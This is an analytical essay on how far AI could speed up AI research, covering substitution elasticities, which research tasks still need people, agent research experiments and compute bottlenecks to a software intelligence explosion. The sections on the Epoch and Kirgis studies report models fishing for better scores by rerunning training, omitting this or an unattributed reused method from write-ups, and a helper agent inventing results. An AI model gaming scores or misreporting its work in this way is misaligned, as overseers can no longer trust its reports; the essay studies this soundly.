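| σ | Human ceiling | Capacity with X = 100 L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 26 |
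| 0.5 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.61 | 370 | 68 |
| 0.67 | 1,100 | 73 |
| 0.83 | 760,000 | 82 |

The ceilings differ so much that they are almost useless as predictions. Capacity varies much less, because a lab with finite AI labour cannot get near the higher ceilings. Going from Jones and Tonetti's σ to the top of Epoch AI's range raises the ceiling by a factor of about 28,000 and capacity by a factor of about three. The value of σ therefore matters most for labs with enormous amounts of AI labour and little for labs that are short of it.

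The economy-wide estimates also combine two effects. A machine can replace a worker on a task, which in a lab raises α, or more of one task can make up for less of another, which is what σ describes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) read the evidence as showing that capital and labour are complements today, and their central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. An AI that could do every research task would remove the human bottleneck even if σ were 0, but σ would still matter just as much if AI could do only half of the tasks.

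So the choice of σ depends on arguments about how research works. One argument for easy substitution is that a lab can do more of the tasks that have become quick. Suppose a team used to spend 12 hours designing a single experiment because the code for each extra variant took days to write. Once the code takes almost no time to write, the team can try twenty rough variants and keep the best, which replaces some of the careful thought but requires more computing power.

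The team may also drop steps that were never essential. As with the stately houses, people did them because they were worth the effort when labor was less valuable. Once researchers' time becomes more valuable, a lab can do without some of the weekly slides and tidy internal reports. Anyone who assumes that tasks keep their old proportions would wrongly count those hours as a bottleneck.

Researchers at METR (2026) reviewed the reasons an acceleration in AI might fizzle out, such as shortages of data and computing power, or AI skills that help only with certain parts of research. They did not find the evidence for any one of these reasons overwhelming, but that does not show that bottlenecks are weak.

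The opposite argument is that some steps have no substitute. If a benchmark's test questions have leaked, another thousand experiments scored on it will be just as misleading. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad part can cancel the value of all the good ones. Similarly, a decision to use a flawed method in a large training run can waste the good work that went into the rest of it.

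Quantity also often fails to replace quality. Tadepalli points out that the standard growth model, which adds all research effort into one total, implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and I think most people who have supervised students would too.

The right value of σ probably differs between pairs of tasks, but the formula allows only one. Writing code and running jobs may replace each other fairly easily, but producing results and judging them probably do not, since more results usually call for more judgement. So far, AI has mostly taken over producing results, leaving people with much of the judging. If that continues, the σ that matters at high automation is the low one between producing and judging, and using an average over all research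 tasks would overestimate the ceiling.

The value of σ should also be higher over longer periods. Within a month, a lab can do little except feed more AI output into its existing routines, which is close to Amdahl's case. Over a few years, it can reorganise around the work AI has made easier.

A lab could estimate σ from its own accounts by tracking how its spending shifts when AI gets cheaper at tasks it already does. If σ is below 1, spending on those tasks should fall relative to spending on human tasks, as it did for computers. The comparison has to use a fixed list of tasks, because automating a new task raises spending on AI tasks relative to human ones, and in 2026 the set of automated tasks was changing every few months.

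## Which research tasks still need people

Any list of what people still do in AI research goes out of date within months, but as of late 2026 several kinds of evidence point to roughly the same tasks. People choose the problem, decide what would count as an answer, judge whether a result is real and notice when a line of work has failed. AI writes most of the code and runs most of the experiments.

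### What the labs count

Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic calculates this share by counting the lines that reach production and tracing as many as it can to Claude. Some of Claude's lines go untraced, and other software automatically generated some of the rest, so people wrote less than the remaining 20%. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

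People therefore write almost no code by hand, but they still direct the coding. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories, weighted each category by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated it. By this measure, Claude completed 26% of R&D work in August with only high-level supervision. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported this as the share of work that Claude "leads".

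The 26% figure is weighted by time, so it is the published count closest to α, the automated share, but it is probably too low. A task counts only if Claude leads it. If Claude does nine tenths of the work and a researcher has to redirect it twice a day, the task presumably falls outside the 26%, even though Claude has removed most of the human hours. Under Amdahl's law, an α of 0.26 would cap the speed-up at 1.35, but AI clearly also saves time on much of the other 74%.

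If the weights come from current timesheets, they could lower the figure further, because a task counts for less the more of it Claude has taken over.

Anthropic also rates its own work, and outsiders have little to check the ratings against. The company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an early example of such access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Even the full evidence did not settle the matter, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very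 uncertain.

A shared list of tasks would at least let outsiders compare one lab with another. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to track the automation of AI research. Its title refers to O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves.

Anthropic's hiring also suggests which work still needs people. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of its recruitment than before, and that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation. Existing staff have taken on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to observe their agents and monitoring chains of agents. Hardly anyone did this work before agents were in use, so part of the human share in late 2026 is work that automation created.

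### Two attempts at a whole research project

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Sol worked from what The Decoder called "a fairly underspecified prompt", and OpenAI said Sol had saved researchers several weeks. But OpenAI already knew how to post-train a model, so this was an easier test than a question whose answer nobody has published.

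Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two research questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference referees would.

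Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, surveying the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

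The agents' first ideas were good too, and both sets of authors recognised hypotheses like the ones they had started with themselves. The problems began with the first bad results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a kind of "proof by example". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

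The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. To try to rule out a fault in their agent software, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all the same failures. Sol did spend its whole model budget, but it did so in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the one it chose.

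*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a numerical target, in which Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 try to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

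On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. The part that worked seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. That result may be weak evidence of what Anthropic's own staff can do with the model, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research before releasing it, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

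Both models then inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5's working gave the reason as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and Sol's left them out. People at Epoch had to check every result, and this kind of checking lowers a lab's maximum speed-up even when AI does the research itself.

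Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no cheating. Their agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. A likely reason is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number, while theirs had to satisfy a reader. If so, giving agents a clear research target may speed them up but make their reports less trustworthy.

### What newer models have done since

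By the time Epoch published, labs had released stronger models, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original even though both used its idea, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the gap. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

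Tests of other kinds of work give similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's routine tasks, including planning research projects, and graded them as they would a colleague. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) added the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* They topped Epoch's index of general capabilities, but none of the six models she tested met the standard for an employee. The same month, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* article described a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, in which agents have twelve hours and must devise their own experiments and ways of measuring success. All five models tested fell below the target.

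Choosing the question is the task researchers have tested least. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody compared those reviews with human decisions, so even the favourable verdicts are uncertain. People also wrote one or two sentences to set the research area, and these changed what kind of research came out, so people had made some of the choice before the agent began.

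All these tests lag behind the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which Fable 5.2 had overtaken by November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR review of public models that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that the capabilities were becoming harder to measure. A failure in July is decent evidence that a task is among the hardest for AI, but weak evidence that AI still can't do it in December.

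### What researchers expected

Researchers had largely predicted this order. David Owen, who later worked on the SDPO test, interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch about which parts of their work AI would take over and when. Leibowich and colleagues separately asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI R&D and to say what would then hold progress back. The broad expectation in this early work was that AI would take over engineering first, and choosing problems, planning research and judging results last.

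Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the largest recent set of interviews. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding while people check its work, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone.

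Late 2026 looks like the middle of that path. The interviewees disagreed about how far apart the stages are. One scientist at a frontier company thought that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research, while academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Judging by the two research projects, the scientist was too optimistic, since the agents did excellent engineering but not excellent research. The sample also leans towards people who take the question seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they found partly through papers on self-improvement and partly through their own contacts.

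### Why these tasks lag

The first of two common explanations is that nobody can score these tasks quickly and automatically. Labs build much of their models' skill through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well over many attempts. Tests can score a program within seconds, so a lab can run millions of attempts. But it may take a year to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and even then the answer is only the opinion of a few experts.

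If this is right, AI should do far better at research that has a good measure of success. Two experiments from Anthropic fit the prediction. In one, the company regularly asks Claude to make the training code for a small model run faster, checking each version for correctness and timing it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

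The other experiment tested whether a weak AI model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while Claude agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The highest-scoring method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

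| Task | What the agent could measure itself against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code (Anthropic) | A timer and correctness checks | About 52-fold, against fourfold for a person |
| Weak model supervising a strong one (Anthropic) | A fixed scale, after each training run | 97%, against 23% for two people |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | Noisy scores, after each training run | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
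| Writing a conference paper (Kirgis and colleagues) | Reviews by other AI systems | Human authors rejected both papers |

The third row complicates the explanation because Epoch's agents had a score and still failed. The scores were noisy enough that agents could raise them by fishing for lucky results, and beating a strong existing method probably took a better idea as well as patient tuning. For agents to succeed, a task therefore needs a score that is easy to obtain and hard to game, and it must be possible to make progress in small steps.

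The second explanation is that research projects are long, and errors build up. METR measures the length of task an AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For software tasks, this time horizon grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of the work. With a time horizon of h hours, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

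(1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task 18% of the time, and a 160-hour task, about a month's work, once in a thousand attempts. Real agents do better when they catch their own mistakes, and 16 hours was a lower bound on the horizon. Still, the calculation shows how an AI that does excellent work on day-long tasks can almost always fail at a month-long one, even if it can do each part.

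The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If errors are the problem, the lag should disappear on its own as horizons grow. Anthropic estimates that horizons have recently doubled about every four months, and at that rate they would be ten times longer in about 13 months. If the missing score is the problem, longer horizons on software tasks will do little to improve research judgement until someone finds a way to train that judgement.

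The logs from Kirgis and colleagues show both poor judgement and the slips that accumulate over long tasks. The agents gradually forgot their instructions, ignoring rules they had acknowledged early on and exceeding the nine-page limit. But poor judgement about evidence did more damage. The decisions that made both projects fail came in the first fourteen hours, and the lead agent caught all five cases the researchers found of a helper agent inventing or misreporting a result. The length of the projects also mattered, because neither agent reversed its bad early choice, though both had days left to do so.

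### Whether judgement is catching up

People who expect full automation reply that AI systems are improving at judgement as they have at every other skill, but later. Anthropic says research taste may be another ability that AI systems "fail at for a time, then get good at".

Anthropic tested various models on 129 moments from its researchers' real work sessions with Claude, choosing moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

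Anthropic acknowledges that the choice of moments favours the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A lab that wants to use the better suggestions therefore has to know when its researcher is about to go wrong, which takes the same judgement it is trying to automate. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone because every model was tested on the same moments, but it depends on one AI system's assessment of another.

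Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but Claude also judged whether those sessions succeeded. Anthropic's automated code reviewer is stronger evidence that AI can check work. Anthropic ran it on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on Claude's website.

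In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. One complained of "hand-picked" traits, as the human grader did. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. If AI can judge research this well, a lab could use its verdicts as the score that research otherwise lacks, and train research judgement by reinforcement learning.

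That conclusion is premature because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewers also listed the fatal flaws among trivial ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" where people gave a plain reject. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Training an AI against an automatic judge would reward it for exploiting that kind of leniency, so the training would work only if the judge stayed hard to fool as the models got better at fooling it.

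People also disagree about how much judgement matters. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, with people still making most of the decisions about direction. The Decoder reported that people make only a single-digit percentage of those decisions, which is a much bolder claim. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up could be at most 100-fold if the human share of the work is 1%, and about 11-fold if it is 9%, not counting any time spent on checking. The exact share therefore matters a great deal, even if Anthropic is right that progress is incremental.

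### People who stay by choice

So far the human share has meant work that AI can't do well enough, such as picking experiments when the model picks badly. Labs also keep people in the process because they want a person to approve, oversee or answer for what happens. For example, a manager may have to sign off on a large training run however good the model's recommendation is. Better AI won't by itself reduce the work that labs choose to keep with people, which shrinks only if someone decides to drop it.

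The same task can belong to both kinds. Epoch's staff had to check the agents' results because the agents had inflated them. Better models might not need this checking, but a lab might continue it even after the inflation stopped, because it could not be sure the problem was gone. A reasonable way to sort the cases is to ask whether the lab would still keep a person on the task if it had good evidence that the AI's decisions were as good. Code review at Anthropic, now a bottleneck, probably belongs to both kinds, because it catches bugs that the automated reviewer misses and makes sure that a person understands what is going into the company's systems.

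A lab may choose to have people approve decisions that AI could make. This doesn't lower α, the share of work that AI *can* do, but it still takes human time, so anyone using Amdahl's formula has to add that time to the human share. In the hypothetical 100-hour project, people spent four hours deciding what to scale up. If AI could do everything, α would be 1 and the formula would set no limit on the speedup. If the lab still kept those four hours for people, it could go at most 25 times faster. Keeping the six hours spent judging results as well would lower the limit to 10 times.

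A lab can reduce this delay without giving up control. Someone who monitors agents while they work, and can stop them, causes no delay unless there is a problem, whereas a required approval lengthens every project that must wait for it. Requiring approval only for the largest decisions, which are rare, causes much less delay than requiring it for every experiment. Drexler also thought that oversight need not slow automated research very much.

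Competition pushes companies to automate the research tasks that still need people. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees were split on whether regulators should draw red lines. Field and colleagues cite a red line proposed in the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. Taken literally, a rule like that would require some human work however capable AI became, and the pace of research would then depend partly on how long people took to approve each step.

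## How research labour becomes AI progress

Tasks that AI can't do and approvals that labs choose to keep both limit how much research labour a lab can get. Ten times the labour also gives less than ten times the progress, because some work is duplicated, ideas get harder to find, and chips for experiments are scarce.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The equation that most people use for this comes from the study of whole economies. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that a country with more researchers should grow faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified version. Economists now call it the semi-endogenous growth model, and in it steady growth needs ever more research effort. Applied to AI software, its main equation is

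dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a lab can train an equally capable model with half the computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the gain since 2019 at about 700-fold, judging by the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model. R is research capacity, and δ is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

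g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, ten times as much research labour makes software improve ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, software improves only 3.2 times as fast, because people chase the same ideas or wait for each other's results. Copies of one AI model could duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they learned from the same data, though they could also be better at sharing what they find.

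The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, improving it by a given percentage takes 2^β times as much effective effort. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep software improving at the same rate forever.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for evidence of β in many industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, they found research effort rising and research productivity falling. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

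From 1971 to 2010, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts this into a β of about 0.2. For the whole US economy he gets about 3, assuming λ is 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each gain required a much smaller increase in research effort in chip design than in the economy as a whole. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which also found that constant research effort does not sustain software progress.

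### A single jump in research capacity

If a lab's software efficiency multiplies by about 2.7 every year (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), and λ and β are both 0.5, the lab has to multiply its research capacity by about 2.7 every year to keep up that pace.

If a new AI tool raises the lab's research capacity tenfold overnight, growth jumps from 1 to 3.2, the square root of ten. Growth after that depends on whether the lab keeps expanding.

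| Time after the jump | Growth if capacity stays flat | Growth if capacity keeps multiplying by 2.7 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 1.1 |

If the lab's capacity stays flat, growth drops below its original pace in under a year and a half. Fast progress has used up the ideas that the new capacity could easily reach, and the lab is no longer adding capacity to make up for this. If it keeps expanding, growth settles back towards its original pace, and the lab's software ends up ten times as efficient as it would have been without the tool. That is a lead of about 2.3 years at the original pace.

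If a lab automates coding and then stops automating, its technology stays more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but the faster improvement doesn't last. For it to last, research capacity would have to keep growing faster than before, either because AI takes over more tasks or because better software itself adds to the research labour.

### The threshold once AI does all the research

Under full automation, a lab that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but the next improvement is 2^β times harder to find. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger.

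The *returns to software research*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation r equals λ/β, so progress under full automation accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same speed if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. People call this acceleration, with chips and human staff held fixed, a software intelligence explosion.

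An r above 1 is not enough by itself to make progress accelerate. A β of 0.2 for Moore's law implies an r of about 5, yet chips did not improve at an ever faster rate, because people did most of the research and their numbers did not grow in proportion to chip density.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for AI in two ways. One compares software progress with the number of papers published in a field, and the other with the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues used the second method with newer figures.

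| What improved | How the effort was measured | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | OpenAI's staff and computing | About 0.96 |
| Language models (Cunningham and colleagues) | Labs' staff and experimental chips | About 1 |

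The ranges are 90% credible intervals. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 0.96 figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI. An earlier survey of several kinds of software by Erdil and colleagues also found that r could exceed 1, though the evidence was mixed.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Counting papers about language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting a lab's own staff leaves out the academic work the lab builds on. Ho and Whitfill think that including academics would probably raise r, because the number of academics and their computing power have grown more slowly than the labs' staff and computing power.

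Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that r is 1 is based on software efficiency tripling every year while staff and experimental chips also tripled. They cite another estimate, by Ho, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using that estimate would raise r to 2.1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Researchers made their discoveries while labs were buying far more chips, and some discoveries help only large models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, helps large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that software for the early stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If labs stopped getting more chips, r would probably fall.

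How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ and β separately, so even a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to predict it. Chan, Winter and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

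If λ were 0.4 and r the same, each doubling would take 93% as long, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about four and a half years. The smaller λ is easier to defend, because a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done, and duplicated work would have the opposite effect. More likely, chips and staff grew together, and the estimate of 1.40 includes progress that came from the chips.

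The equation also fails when research labour becomes enormous, because it sets no limit on how much work people or AI systems can do in parallel. Unlimited labour would therefore produce unlimited progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher such as Alec Radford could not finish AI research in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

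### The second input: chips for experiments

Experiments take up most of the computing that labs use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing for the final training runs of its models. The rest went to training that did not directly produce a released model.

If AI supplies more labour and the number of chips stays the same, each experiment gets more thought but the lab cannot run many more of them. Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect by assuming that labour and chips substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1, the middle case in which neither can completely block progress. Labs seem to spend about two-thirds of their research money on chips, so extra labour counts for only a third as much as an equal increase in both. That cuts every central estimate of r to between 0.3 and 0.6, too low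 for an explosion even under full automation. Only the top of the range for language models, 3.2, would still be above 1 after the cut, and only slightly.

At an elasticity below 1, a shortage of chips caps the speed of research no matter how much labour there is, much like the limit set by human work in the Baumol section. In Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even a fairly mild bottleneck, with an elasticity of 0.83, means that unlimited superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would be an enormous gain, but a one-off jump of the kind described above.

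So far only one study has tried to measure this elasticity at AI labs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing got much cheaper relative to salaries over the decade. If chips can easily replace researchers, labs should have responded by buying far more chips per employee, so Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from the size of that response.

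They tried two versions of the calculation:

| What labs combine with labour | Elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace chips |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour can't replace experiments |

The true elasticity cannot be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the two inputs cannot replace each other at all. The versions give different results because they measure the price differently. A unit of computing became cheaper, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as people do when a good substitute falls in price. But the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, so researchers' work apparently could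 not replace them.

Under the first version, an explosion after full automation requires only that r be above 1, but under the second it requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu's first result looks less robust than they report. They say their results held up in every variation they tried, but when they calculated the price of computing another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. In their model, an elasticity below 1 implies a compute bottleneck rather than an explosion, though the estimate's margin of error includes 1. For the years from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with wide uncertainty.

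The second version has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each lab used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the lab used to train its models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for training that year. The exact ratio doesn't matter to their method, but a change in it over time would. By fixing the ratio, they assumed that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, although this is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

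Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and the data are not enough to choose between the versions. That choice depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from experiments on small ones.

Better software may also loosen the limit because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, it reduces the compute each experiment needs. A lab whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. But if it uses the gain to train a more capable model, and experiments have to scale up with that model, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

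### The slow corporations

With so little data, some people have turned to a thought experiment. *Slow Corporations as an Intuition Pump for AI R&D Automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies that get the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
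| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | Mixed, as at a leading lab today | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers match the best human researchers and work 50 times faster. They do 50 years' worth of work in a calendar year, so the lab has very few chips for that much work.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week. Because the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp resembles the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, the post argues that automation should also speed up software progress at least tenfold, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who finds this too high has to explain why more labour happens to stop helping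 at today's mix of labour and chips.

The argument works against the extreme view that only chips matter, because that view implies all three companies would make the same progress. It is much weaker against the view that labour and chips are hard to substitute for each other. One analogy is a farmer who grows wheat with land and water. Taking away most of the water ruins the harvest, but a hundred times more water on the same land hardly improves it. Labs could be in the same position if they have already balanced their spending on labour and chips.

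The constant-elasticity formula shows how much this could matter. This example gives chips two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and ignores the differences in talent. After the author's allowance for duplicated work, SlowCorp has about 1/154 as much effective labour as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much.

| Elasticity between labour and chips | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of |
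|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 31 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.83 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 1.5 |

The two steps match only when the elasticity is 1. Below that, a larger slowdown for SlowCorp implies a smaller speed-up for AutomatedCorp. On these assumptions, if SlowCorp would be ten times slower, the elasticity is near 0.83 and AutomatedCorp would be only about three times faster. Better researchers would increase that speed-up, but I don't know by how much. Still, a strong feeling that SlowCorp would be much slower is poor evidence that automation would bring a large speed-up, and may even be evidence against it.

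The post's answer to the wheat example is that AI research kept advancing between 2012 and 2025 while its computing grew by a factor of more than ten million, so the useful range of inputs seems unlikely to be narrow. A commenter replied that labs may be short of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that the number of these experiments did not grow ten-million-fold because the models grew too. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on the same point.

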